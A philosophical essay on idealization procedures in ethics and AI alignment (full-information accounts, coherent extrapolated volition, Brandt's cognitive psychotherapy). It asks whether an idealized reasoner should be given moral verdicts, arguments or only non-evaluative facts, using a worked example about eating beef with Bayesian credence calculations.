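# Verdicts, Arguments or Facts: What an Idealization Procedure May Give an Idealized Reasoner

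## Idealization procedures and the three things they can supply

An idealization procedure is a specified way of improving a person's knowledge or reasoning, in thought or simulation, to learn what she would then want or judge. Moral philosophers have used such procedures since the eighteenth century to explain what makes a moral judgment correct, and since the nineteenth to explain what is good for a person. More recently, some researchers have proposed such a procedure as the goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI), because they think its builders should not trust their own present opinions about what is good.

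The idealized reasoner is the improved version of the person, and her conclusions are the procedure's output. The supplier is whoever or whatever chooses and presents the materials used to improve her, such as a philosopher writing a thought experiment or a program running a simulation. A supply rule specifies what the supplier may provide. The main options are moral verdicts, arguments, and facts with no evaluation in them.

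### Why anyone idealizes

People often want things only because they are misinformed. On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author describe someone who wants to drink from a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. People can also fail to want something because they don't know how much they would enjoy it. Sobel's other example is a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it.

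The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, makes the point with two boxes, exactly one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks a friend for box A. The friend knows that it is in box B. Handing over box A would give Fred what he asked for but wouldn't help him, because he wanted "the box containing the diamond" and only guessed that it was A. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. Working out what he would have asked for is a small idealization procedure, which changes one of Fred's beliefs, leaves the rest of him the same, and considers what he would then choose.

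Bad reasoning is a separate problem, and more facts may not fix it. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, this person would see and prefer a way that takes three ropes and a teddy bear. They may have known all the relevant facts from the start.

Idealization looks innocent in the box case because Fred needs only one fact, and nobody would dispute which one. Yudkowsky follows it with a much harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and the question for him is what the code of a safe and benevolent AI should look like. To answer, he would need years of education in disciplines unknown to his people, and he would have to settle moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. The choice of teacher and syllabus could decide his answer. Yudkowsky concedes that versions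 of Fred whose lives diverged by chance would probably write different AIs, and he wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of them.

Two families of theory need a supply rule. On a full-information account, a person's good is what she would want, for herself or for her actual self, if she were fully and vividly informed. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of asking judges acquainted with both options, and counts Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among those who developed or endorsed it. crazy88 and the co-author describe a case that the words "for her actual self" are meant to handle. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the showing times, but a fully informed version of her would already know them and would not want to look. So several philosophers ask what the informed version would advise the uninformed one to do.

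The other family is extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what a person would want if she knew more, had considered more arguments and understood herself better. His proposal for AI, coherent extrapolated volition, applies this to all living humans and acts where their extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, gives three directions in which to extrapolate:

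- Increased knowledge. Your friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and you bring lemonade because that is what he would want if he knew.
- Increased consideration of arguments. A man set on revenge against the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time.
- Increased reflectivity, meaning more self-knowledge and to some degree more self-control. A campaigner against green shoes, who thinks he acts from goodness of heart, might change his mind on seeing a printout of his own emotions and the bitterness in it.

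The first two directions already separate facts from arguments, though the examples make the distinction less clear. Much of what one would tell the avenger consists of facts about the effects of revenge, and the printout is a set of facts about the campaigner himself. Nothing on the list involves simply telling someone the right answer.

### Ana's case

A hypothetical example makes it easier to compare the three things a procedure can supply. Ana eats beef and has a credence of 0.3 that doing so is wrong, where credence is degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

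A verdict is a bare evaluative conclusion, given without its grounds. The supplier tells Ana, "Eating beef is wrong," and stops there. How far she moves depends on how much she trusts the supplier. Suppose she thinks that it gives the correct verdict nine times in ten, whichever way the truth lies. By Bayes' rule her new credence is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

If the supplier had told her that eating beef is permissible, the same trust would have lowered her credence to 0.03 / 0.66, or about 0.05. Neither calculation uses any facts about cattle.

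An argument consists of premises and the steps meant to lead from them to a conclusion. For example, Ana might be given an argument with three premises: (1) it is wrong to cause an animal serious pain for a benefit that one could get nearly as well without doing so, (2) by eating beef, Ana causes cattle serious pain, and (3) she could get nearly all the benefit of beef from other food. The conclusion is that it is wrong for her to eat beef. Suppose she gives the premises credences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 and treats them as independent. The probability that all three are true is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, and since the conclusion follows from them, she cannot consistently give it less than that. Her credence of 0.3 in the conclusion is too low, so she has to change something, but the argument does not determine what. She can raise her credence in the conclusion, or she can decide that she never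 believed premise 1 as firmly as she thought and lower her credence in it to 0.47, which lets her stay at 0.3. A verdict gives her no such choice, because it contains no part that she could reject while keeping the others.

A non-evaluative fact is a truth that can be stated without words such as good, right, cruel or ought. For example, the supplier might truthfully tell Ana that the farm that produces her butcher's beef burns the horn buds off its calves with a hot iron and no anaesthetic. "The farm treats its calves cruelly" would not qualify, because "cruelly" adds a judgment to the description. How the fact affects Ana's credence of 0.3 depends on what she already cares about. If she thought beef was probably fine because farm animals seldom feel much pain, her credence should rise. If she thinks animal pain doesn't matter morally, she can accept every detail and keep her credence at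 0.3.

Supplying an argument overlaps with supplying facts. The second and third premises of Ana's argument are more or less non-evaluative, so a supplier restricted to facts could give her evidence for both. It could not give her the first premise, the moral principle that makes them a reason to stop eating beef. She would have to already hold that principle or reach it herself.

### Defining what is right and finding it out

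Whether a procedure may supply a verdict, an argument or a fact depends on what the procedure is for. Some procedures define the answer, so that eating beef being wrong for Ana consists in her idealized self concluding that it is. Other procedures are used to find the answer, in which case something else settles whether eating beef is wrong and idealizing Ana is a way of finding out.

The literature includes both procedures that define what is valuable and procedures for learning what is valuable, sometimes under the same name. According to crazy88 and their co-author, full-information theorists usually mean to define what is of value to a person, while extrapolating an individual's volition is only meant to help an AI learn what she values with reasonable accuracy. Yet Arbital's entry on extrapolated volition as a normative theory identifies what is right with the result of the extrapolation,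 which makes it a definition.

If the idealization procedure is an instrument, so that the wrongness of eating beef doesn't depend on Ana's idealized opinion, then a verdict from a reliable supplier is testimony, like a doctor's diagnosis, and Ana is right to move from 0.3 to 0.79 in response. Learning morality this way isn't circular, though it may have other problems.

A problem arises if the procedure defines the answer and the supply rule is "give her all the true moral verdicts." If "eating beef is wrong" is one of those verdicts, the supplier gives it to idealized Ana, who trusts the supplier completely and so concludes that eating beef is wrong, which by the definition makes the verdict true. If eating beef is instead permissible, the same steps make that verdict true. Each supposition confirms itself, so the definition fails to pick an answer. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal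 Observer Theory* states the general rule that one cannot define the ideal conditions by their getting the right results, "on pain of circularity". Accordingly, Roderick Firth's ideal observer, whose reactions are supposed to fix what is right, knows everything about the *non-ethical* facts, as Ben-Moshe reports.

Giving Ana facts about calves is not circular, because they are true whatever she concludes. Whether giving her arguments is circular depends on the rule for admitting them. A rule that admits every sound argument, meaning a valid one with true premises, is circular in the defining setting, because the supplier must know whether the moral premise is true, and that again depends on the procedure's output.

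The Arbital entry on the normative theory has an example close to Ana's. If a highly intelligent AI that you have good reason to trust reports that you would turn against eating cows if you reflected on the question long enough, you have learned something about whether eating them is right. The actual Ana can legitimately learn from such a report, even if the procedure defines rightness, because the AI is reporting the result of a computation that she cannot run herself. But if idealized Ana receives the same report as one of her inputs, it becomes a prediction of what she will conclude after hearing the prediction.

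Defining procedures face a more basic challenge, which Sobel takes from the philosopher David Enoch. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and there would be no reason, or at least not this one, to charge the battery. Similarly, if Ana's conclusion is right merely because she reaches it, it is unclear why a procedure should improve her first.

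Sobel answers that a desire formed under a false picture is not really for the option as it is. The improvements are meant to show a person what each option would be like, including how it would feel, which is a matter of non-evaluative fact. He compares this to a careful test of someone's favorite ice cream, where the tester has her cleanse her palate and varies the order of the flavors without knowing in advance which should win. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* replies to Sobel. If Sobel is right, his reason supports supplying facts and vivid experience but not verdicts, since Ana would learn nothing about what either option is like from "eating beef is wrong". But he confines the defense to a person's own well-being, and Ana's question is a moral one, so applying it here takes a further step.

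### Five tests for a supply rule

We should first ask whether a supply rule corrects error, since error was the reason to idealize. Ana could be wrong about cattle. She could be reasoning badly, as she is if she holds the three premises at the strengths given above and stays at 0.3. Or she could be wrong about herself, if she thinks her tolerance of beef is a considered view when it comes from loyalty to a family of ranchers. Facts can correct her mistakes about cattle and about herself, but they leave her to correct bad reasoning on her own.

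The result must also still be Ana's own. Railton wanted an account of a person's good that would not be "intolerably alienating" to her. Sobel argues that this doesn't limit her good to what she now desires, since butter pecan ice cream can suit someone who has never tried it. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person and how firm the steps were that led to it. At short distance, Ana would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the wish became obvious in retrospect, and at long distance she would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky wants humans to keep to short distances with one another, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final. An idealization procedure can hardly be so strict, because it would then miss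 most of the errors that take time to see.

Third, the rule must not presuppose the answer. The circle above is the plainest violation, but a procedure that only finds things out can fail here too. If its designers count any move away from beef as moral progress and choose Ana's materials accordingly, they have built in their own answer. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a historical example. Ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence with their own values would have asked for glorious deaths in battle, and someone today who defines progress as movement toward liberal democratic values likewise assumes the destination is already known. The entry instead proposes specifying the kind of change that counts, such as changes in moral belief that come with learning new facts, and leaving the direction open.

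The fourth test is resistance to steering. Steering means moving a reasoner to a conclusion the supplier chose, by means that would have worked whether or not it was true. An honest supplier's verdict isn't steering, because it would have been different had the truth been different, but Ana would hear the same sentence from a dishonest supplier who was steering her. Arguments can steer too, which is why the Arbital entry on the normative theory allows them only "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". In the defining setting there is no independent truth to compare with, so the test is instead whether the supplier could have brought Ana to the opposite conclusion without breaking the supply rule.

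The last test is stability, meaning that the answer should not change when the same materials are presented in another order or on another day. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for the degree to which an extrapolation gives different or unpredictable results, and "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Time can also cause instability. Sobel argued in 1994 that a person's outlook changes over the years, so she has many idealized versions, some of which give conflicting advice. This is the objection that crazy88 and the co-author call "too many voices". Picking one moment looks arbitrary, and combining the versions requires a way to weigh them against each other, so the two suggest a simulated parliament in which the versions vote and trade. Yudkowsky wants a young AI to stop and call a programmer, instead of guessing, when it meets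 too much spread and muddle. But low spread proves little by itself. If a supplier tells Ana on every run that eating beef is wrong, and she trusts it, she will give the same answer every time.

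## Supplying verdicts

The simplest supply rule is to tell the idealized reasoner the answer. If eating beef is wrong, the supplier tells Ana so, and she has one fewer error. The rule takes little effort to apply, and it corrects errors that facts about cattle would not, such as Ana's repeated failure to draw an inference from things she already believes.

Moral deference is accepting a moral verdict because someone else holds it, without grasping the grounds. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) introduces the debate about it with a case close to Ana's, in which you ask a friend whether you may eat meat and simply trust her answer. The dispute is over what Hills calls pure moral testimony, where the friend gives no reasons and you take her word. Nobody objects to trusting her on whether animals can suffer, or to weighing her advice yourself.

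Philosophers in this debate are thinking of people who have lives to lead and characters to maintain. Idealized Ana has neither and exists to yield a correct output, so an objection that works against deference by the actual Ana may not work against deference by the idealized Ana.

### Risk, bias and skill

In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that, other things being equal, we are morally obliged to minimize the risk of acting wrongly, and that deferring to a moral expert is therefore sometimes required. Ana's case shows how strong this argument can be. Her credence that eating beef is wrong is 0.3, so she runs a 30% risk of acting wrongly if she goes on eating it. If she instead asks an advisor that is right nine times in ten and follows its recommendation, she acts wrongly only if eating beef is wrong and the advisor mistakenly permits it, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.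 If she goes on eating beef without asking because she would rather work the question out herself, her risk is ten times as high.

People take moral advice all the time, as Sliwa (2012) points out in *In defense of moral testimony*, and mostly it looks harmless. A couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money. A girl can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. Both ask someone whose judgment they trust, and Sliwa thinks they are right to, partly because their own judgment may be biased. The couple would save money if asking were fair, and even if they suspect themselves of bias, they can't tell how large it is. If they go on thinking after getting the advice, they may talk themselves out of it.

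Sliwa's other reason is that seeing unfairness in a situation takes skill, like reading an X-ray, and some people have had more practice than others.

Bias is a problem for any procedure that relies on long reflection. If Ana tolerates beef out of loyalty to a family of ranchers, she could reflect for a century and rationalize the whole time. A designer could try to remove the bias but would have to find it first, whereas a verdict from someone without ranchers in the family avoids it.

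However, Sliwa's own discussion of eating meat counts against supplying verdicts in the cases where a designer would most want to. She discusses the case of Eleanor, who believes that eating meat is wrong because a normally reliable friend told her so. Sliwa agrees that something has gone wrong, but she attributes it to the controversy over eating meat. Many thoughtful and generally reliable people think that eating meat is fine, and if Eleanor had asked one of them, she would have ended up with the opposite belief. Sliwa compares her to someone who has bought a supposed Monet and can't settle whether it is genuine by picking an expert, because the experts disagree.

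An idealization procedure is mostly for questions like Eleanor's. Nobody needs one to learn that Ana shouldn't kick her dog.

Hills doubts that controversy explains all of the unease about deference. Disagreement should shake your confidence in your own judgment as much as in your friend's, yet people feel they ought to think for themselves. She also points out that your friend needs to be right only about this question, not about everything, but it is hard to see how anyone would check that when the question is controversial. The advisor's "nine times in ten" must come from a track record, and on beef there is no agreed list of correct answers to score the advisor against. A designer could score the supplier on easy questions and hope that its accuracy carries over to the hard ones.

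### What Ana would not understand

Hills's own objection is that a verdict gives Ana no moral understanding. To understand why something is wrong, on her account, a person must judge that it is wrong, judge correctly what makes it wrong, and have six abilities. Suppose that eating beef is wrong because it causes cattle serious pain for a benefit Ana could nearly get without it. She would then be able to:

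- follow someone else's explanation of why eating beef is wrong
- explain it in her own words
- conclude that eating beef is wrong when she learns about the pain and the small benefit
- reach a similar conclusion in a similar case, for instance that buying a down pillow is wrong if workers pluck live geese for it and other fillings are almost as comfortable
- name the pain and the small benefit as the reason when someone tells her only that eating beef is wrong
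- do the same for the pillow

Being told "eating beef is wrong" gives her none of these. Hills thinks people acquire them through practice, as they do know-how, and seldom through testimony.

She gives two reasons why the abilities matter. One is moral character, since a virtuous person responds to moral reasons directly. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right isn't responding to what makes it right, so in Hills's view his action lacks moral worth. Hills doesn't conclude that everyone should always refuse testimony, because people with poor moral judgment may do better to let someone else tell them what to do. Similarly, someone who can't stop after one glass of wine shouldn't imitate a virtuous person who drinks one and stops.

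None of this is a problem for a reasoner built only to give correct output. Idealized Ana serves no customers, and nobody will admire or blame her.

The other reason is that understanding lets a person judge new cases correctly, and this reason still applies to Ana. Unless the supplier has a verdict for every question the procedure will face, she has to generalize from the verdicts she got. Suppose she hears that eating beef is wrong and guesses that the reason is methane from cattle. She might then recommend chicken. If the real reason is the animals' pain, switching to chicken could make things worse, since it takes many chickens to replace one cow. So she can be unreliable on closely related questions even though every verdict she received was true.

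Another complaint, which Hills takes from the philosopher Robert Howell, applies here in a changed form. Howell worries that someone who learns from testimony that she should help the needy may know it without being motivated to help, leaving her judgment cut off from the rest of her character. Hills answers that people can be moved by what they are told, and that moral intuition doesn't guarantee motivation either. The defect of character doesn't matter for an idealized reasoner, but the missing motivation does matter on a full-information account, because the procedure's answer depends on what Ana *wants*, not what she judges. If the verdict changes her judgment but not her appetite for beef, the procedure returns the same answer as before.

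Philosophers also dispute what moral understanding is. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that it is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list is too narrow because it can't account for the importance of first-personal experience. On that view, a supplier might do more for Ana by letting her spend a day at the farm than by drilling her in explanations. In *Idealization in Moral Understanding*, Waggoner (2025) argues that understanding deepens as a person grasps more of the reasons, including those that are outweighed. For a deeper understanding, Ana would also need to see the reasons for eating beef. Waggoner's subtitle is "Grasping Less but Acting Better", and if she is right that this can happen, a designer who cares only about the output shouldn't assume that the reasoner with the deepest understanding gives the best answers.

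Ana could still start from a verdict. Hills allows that trusting a reliable source may be a first step toward understanding. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* makes the similar point that deference seems to be a necessary part of moral education. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes testimony that a hearer merely defers to from testimony in which speaker and hearer cooperate, and argues that the cooperative kind can produce understanding. But once the supplier answers Ana's "why?", it is giving her premises she can test, so it is supplying arguments.

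### Knowledge that one may not use

Sarah McGrath examined the oddity of moral deference in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). In later work quoted by Sliwa, she presents it as a problem for moral realists, who think that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. People readily defer to experts about deep and unobvious facts of the physical world, but deferring about morality seems more peculiar. If there were also deep and unobvious moral facts, one would expect some people to be better at finding them, and deferring to those people should seem "no more peculiar than deference about scientific matters or geography".

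*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference may seem odd because deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than you are, is suspicious on any subject, and in morality we tend to be one another's peers. If that is the whole explanation, deferring to a supplier that really was better placed than Ana would not be suspicious. But if moral deference seems odd because there are no independent moral facts, a supplier has nothing to report, and the verdict rule fails however reliable the supplier is on other subjects.

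Robert Hopkins distinguishes two objections to relying on moral testimony. The first is that testimony can't give anyone moral knowledge. The second is that it can, but a further norm forbids people to use that knowledge. Hopkins thinks the second objection is stronger, and suggests that the norm requires people to grasp the moral reasons for themselves.

Hills sees only weak arguments for the claim that testimony can never give moral knowledge, which might seem to defeat the verdict rule if true. Some philosophers treat moral knowledge as a skill like swimming, which nobody acquires by being told about it. But some moral knowledge is of a proposition, such as that one should be kind rather than patronising, and people can learn propositions from others. Hills also notes that testimony might pass on true beliefs even if it didn't pass on knowledge. True beliefs are enough for a procedure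 that only needs the right output.

Hopkins's norm applies to whoever uses the simulation's output, though it is hard to see how a requirement on responsible adults could bind the simulation itself. When the actual Ana reads that her idealized self has turned against beef, and accepts this conclusion without knowing the reasons for it, she is deferring. She would be deferring even if the supplier had given her idealized self only facts or only excellent arguments. A designer who accepts the norm would therefore have to make the simulation report the grounds for its conclusion as well as the conclusion, and a reasoner who had received only verdicts would have no grounds to report.

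Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, proposes an asymmetry that would make verdicts safer. She thinks that moral testimony can give people knowledge, but that false moral testimony never justifies the false belief, because anyone who receives it always has evidence against it. She calls the proposal speculative. Even if it is correct, it concerns what Ana would be justified in believing. Ana might ignore the contrary evidence and believe the false verdict anyway, and the procedure would take its answer from that belief.

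### The circularity dilemma

So far, the supplier has had a correct verdict to pass on. But if the procedure is supposed to define what is right, it is unclear where that verdict could come from.

1. By definition, eating beef is wrong for Ana if and only if idealized Ana concludes that it is.
2. The supply rule gives idealized Ana the true verdict before she reaches her conclusion.
3. Something has to make that verdict true. It is either her own conclusion or some independent standard.
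4. If it is her own conclusion, the supplier must take the verdict from a judgment that she forms partly by hearing the verdict. The procedure is circular.
5. If it is an independent standard, the standard already settles whether eating beef is wrong. Idealizing Ana adds nothing, and the definition in step 1 was mistaken.

How bad the circle is depends on how Ana reacts to the verdict. If F(v) is the conclusion she reaches after hearing verdict v, the supplier needs a v for which F(v) = v, since only then is the verdict true. If Ana trusts the supplier completely, both verdicts qualify, which is the self-confirming case from before. If she ignores the supplier, only one qualifies, but the supplier finds it by seeing what she concludes without help, so supplying it contributes nothing to her conclusion. If she believes the opposite of whatever she hears, no verdict qualifies.

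A designer might avoid the circle by supplying verdicts only on *other* questions. Ana could be told that it is wrong to torment a dog and work out for herself what follows about calves. But the verdict about dogs needs a source too. If it came from an earlier run of the procedure, the designer has to order the questions so that no answer depends on itself, and Ana has to answer the earliest ones without any verdicts. The later answers then depend on those early ones, for which the designer still needs some other supply rule.

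The charge that the procedure is idle is related to Enoch's more general attack on idealization in *Why Idealize?* (2005), the source of the watch example. Enoch uses the example to reject greater accuracy as a reason for idealizing. Sobel reports that Enoch also considers three other reasons.

One reply to Enoch is that idealized desires give more plausible results than actual ones. He answers that many possible theories would give the right results, so a theory needs something else in its favor. Another reply is that people already try to get better acquainted with their options when they are unsure what is good for them. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps falsely, that there is an independent fact to find. The last reply is that a philosopher could admit to revising the ordinary idea of value instead of describing it. Enoch concedes that his argument does little to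 undermine this reply.

Enoch and other critics suspect idealizers of rigging the procedure to produce answers they already accept. Sobel replies that idealization would be a strange way to rig anything, since nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want, and someone set on a particular answer would choose a more predictable procedure. This reply is not available to defenders of a rule that supplies verdicts, which leaves them in a worse position than the theorists Enoch was attacking. Such a rule is more predictable, and someone rigging the procedure would choose it over any other supply rule.

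The debate about idealization in general continues. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, replies to critics and defends basing reasons on idealized desires rather than actual ones. An analogy with color suggests how such a defense might go. Perhaps a tomato is red because of how it looks to people, yet someone who sees it under an orange street lamp can still get its color wrong. Better light is then an improvement even though no redness exists apart from how things look. This analogy helps someone who supplies the reasoner with facts, because they can claim to be improving the light, but it doesn't help someone who supplies verdicts, because telling the viewer that the tomato is red doesn't improve the light.

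When the procedure is only an instrument, the circle disappears, but the practical question remains of why anyone would idealize Ana if a reliable supplier is available. Suppose that the supplier is right 90% of the time, that Ana's own reflection is right 80% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the two answers start out equally likely. When they disagree, the supplier is right with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 0.69, so it is better to go with the supplier. Ana's reflection therefore never changes which answer to accept, but it does affect how confident to be. When they agree, the probability that they are right rises to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02) ≈ 0.97.

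### Forecasts of one's own verdict

In Arbital's case, a trusted AI reports that you would not want to eat cows if you thought about it for a while. This looks like a way out of the dilemma because the AI only has to forecast your conclusion and needs no moral standard of its own.

Arbital compares this to counting sand. You could ask a superintelligence how many grains your own brain would say were on a beach if it knew everything relevant and thought very quickly. The answer would tell you how many grains there are, although your brain doesn't determine the number. Rightness is supposed to work the same way, as the output of a fixed function that each person's mind approximates badly. A pill that made you think murder was right would not make it right, because the function stays as it was when you used the word "right".

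"You would approve of this after taking the pill" may accurately forecast Ana's future opinion, but it is no evidence about beef. The AI has to model a process that she would accept as reflection. Arbital's definition therefore allows standards that separate valid arguments from those that merely change a mind. Its example of what to exclude is a rotating pattern of spiral pixels that effectively hacks the viewer's brain.

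A reliable forecast of what a good process would conclude can still be weak evidence if the process is sometimes wrong. Suppose Ana thinks the AI predicts her reflective conclusion correctly 95% of the time. If that conclusion defines the answer, the forecast "you would conclude that eating beef is wrong" should raise her credence from 0.3 to 0.285 / 0.32 ≈ 0.89. Suppose instead that her reflection is only a way of finding the answer, and she thinks it gets moral questions right 80% of the time. The predicted conclusion is then true when the AI and her reflection are both right or both wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77, and her credence should rise only to 0.231 / 0.392 ≈ 0.59.

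These numbers are for the actual Ana, who hears the forecast from outside the reflection it describes. If the AI tells idealized Ana the forecast partway through her reflection, the trouble with F returns. If she trusts the AI fully, she would fulfil "you will conclude that it is permissible" just as readily as "you will conclude that it is wrong". The AI could therefore choose her conclusion, and its perfect record of accuracy would not show that it had steered her. To be useful, the forecast must describe a reflection in which idealized Ana doesn't hear it. And if the actual Ana hears the forecast, thinks about beef for a year and comes to agree, her agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because she knew from the start what she was predicted to conclude.

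### How far a verdict should move Ana

In the first calculation, Ana's credence rose from 0.3 to 0.79 on the word of an advisor who was right 90% of the time. She assumed it was trying to get the answer right. Suppose she now thinks there is a 50% chance that the advisor would say "wrong" whether or not that was true, perhaps because whoever built it wanted people to give up beef.

If eating beef is wrong, the probability that she hears "wrong" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If eating beef is permissible, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Her new credence should be

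(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.55) = 0.285 / 0.67 ≈ 0.43.

The same sentence that took her most of the way to giving up beef now leaves her thinking that beef is probably fine. Even a modest suspicion has a large effect:

| Chance that the advisor would say "wrong" regardless | Ana's credence after hearing "wrong" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.43 |
| 75% | 0.35 |
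| 100% | 0.30 |

Making the advisor more skilled doesn't help much. Even if it were infallible whenever it was trying, a 50% chance that it wasn't trying would limit Ana's credence to 0.3 / 0.65 ≈ 0.46. Asking a second advisor doesn't help much either if the same people built both. Two honest advisors with independent errors who both answered "wrong" would raise her credence to 0.97, but if there is a 50% chance that both would say "wrong" regardless, the second raises it by less than a percentage point. An answer of "permissible" would still be informative. An advisor that wasn't trying would not have given that answer, so Ana could trust it as she would an honest advisor's and lower her credence to about 0.05.

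Strong prior beliefs give some protection. Sliwa imagines a trusted doctor who recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, and says that a rational patient would weigh this advice against what else she knows about cyanide. Likewise, if Ana has a credence of 0.01 that torturing a dog for fun is permissible, and an honest advisor who is right 90% of the time says that it is, her credence should rise only to about 0.08. But Ana's credence about beef is 0.3, and people idealize to answer questions on which they have no firm opinion.

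All these calculations depend on Ana being suspicious of the supplier, and an idealized reasoner may not be. If the designer tells her that the supplier is reliable, the chance in the table's first column becomes zero, and the bare sentence "eating beef is wrong" gives her no reason to raise it. The designer can measure the supplier's influence by running the procedure twice, changing only that sentence. If Ana ends at 0.79 after "eating beef is wrong" and at 0.05 after "eating beef is permissible", the whole difference comes from what the supplier said.

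## Supplying only non-evaluative facts

Designers who don't trust a supplier's verdicts might still let it supply facts. The supplier tells Ana about calves, hot irons, nutrition and her own motives, and she works out what these facts mean for her dinner. Richard Brandt developed the most detailed procedure of this kind in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called it cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett says in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the name is misleading because Brandt took only certain elements from what therapists do.

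### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt proposed replacing talk of what is good with talk of what a person would want after the procedure. He meant this as a reform of ordinary language, so he falls under Enoch's concession to philosophers who revise the idea of value rather than describe it.

The procedure confronts a desire with relevant information "by repeatedly representing it, in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time". Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive or be produced by this procedure, and irrational if it would not survive. He is concerned with intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. If Ana wants beef only because it contains iron, learning that lentils contain iron might be enough to change her mind. An intrinsic desire for the taste would be harder to change with information.

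Brandt admits three kinds of information: propositions accepted by the science of the person's day, other factual propositions with publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic. A proposition counts as relevant if having it in mind would causally affect what the person wants or does. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, stresses that Brandt expects the results to settle practical questions. In Brandt's example, a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles should ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

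Repetition matters because people can know a fact without being affected by it. Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, gives the example of a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 he will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but finds 60 too far away to worry about. On Brandt's theory, he needs to picture this fact clearly and repeatedly at the times when he wants to smoke.

Much of the treatment undoes associations formed in childhood. In another of Piper's examples, an infant learns to associate condensed milk with being cared for, and as an adult craves it so much that he neglects his friends. The craving is irrational on Brandt's view because it rests on a false assumption that care and condensed milk always go together. Ana might similarly love beef because her family was happiest at Sunday dinner. If she often reminded herself that the happiness came from the company, she might or might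 not find that she likes beef less than she thought.

Brandt allows the desire to change only through reflection on information, and he bans four other influences. Sennett explains that Brandt saw each as a way for values to enter the procedure.

- **Prestige.** If Ana gives up beef because a famous philosopher did, she is deferring. This ban keeps out verdicts that work through trust in the speaker.
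- **Evaluative language.** Calling the farm "barbaric" gives Ana a judgment along with the description, and she might absorb it without noticing.
- **Reward and punishment.** Friends who praised Ana whenever she ordered lentils could train her to prefer them. They could train her to prefer steak in the same way.
- **Artificially induced feelings.** A drug that made Ana sick at the smell of beef would give her an aversion to it, but so would the same drug with lentils. Brandt's own example is relaxation, which might make her more willing to accept whatever she hears.

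Sennett doubts that the evidence supports a purely cognitive procedure. Brandt relied on research into effective therapies, but many of these combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, and the facts may have little effect alone. Sennett also asks why Brandt still wants the facts presented vividly, repeatedly and at the right time, since these requirements don't seem purely cognitive either. For example, a person can properly believe that a bridge is closed after hearing it once.

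Sennett grants that these elements may be more innocuous than the banned ones, because they don't seem to depend on anyone's existing values. This partly defends Brandt, who wanted the bans to keep values out, but it doesn't address the evidence. If facts change desires only when patients are relaxed, a procedure that forbids relaxation may leave most of Ana's desires unchanged.

### Railton's informed adviser

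Railton's account has a similar rule about what the reasoner is given but uses a different output. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, quotes Railton's definition of a person's good as what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and made no errors of thought or of means-end reasoning. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, restates this as an "advice model", in which the informed self advises the actual one.

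As with the film showing times, this matters when the information itself changes what a person wants. If Ana needs her appendix out, vivid knowledge of surgery might give her a horror of operations, which could count against the operation in Brandt's procedure. In Railton's, the informed Ana could feel the same horror and still want the actual Ana to have the operation.

However, Railton's informed self also has to be free of error, and information alone can't guarantee that. Railton can stipulate it in his definition, but a designer who wants to simulate such a person has to find a way to make her reason well.

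### What the rule gains

Supplying only facts avoids the circle that ruined the verdict rule, even if Ana's idealized conclusion defines the answer.

Any change in Ana's desires is also her own response. If she stops wanting beef after hearing about the horn buds, it is because the fact engaged a concern she already had, and someone without that concern would have been unmoved. The supplier also loses its easiest means of control. It could move her to 0.79 or to 0.05 by changing one word of a verdict, but it can't reverse the fact about the hot iron without lying. Its choice of which facts to mention can still have a large effect.

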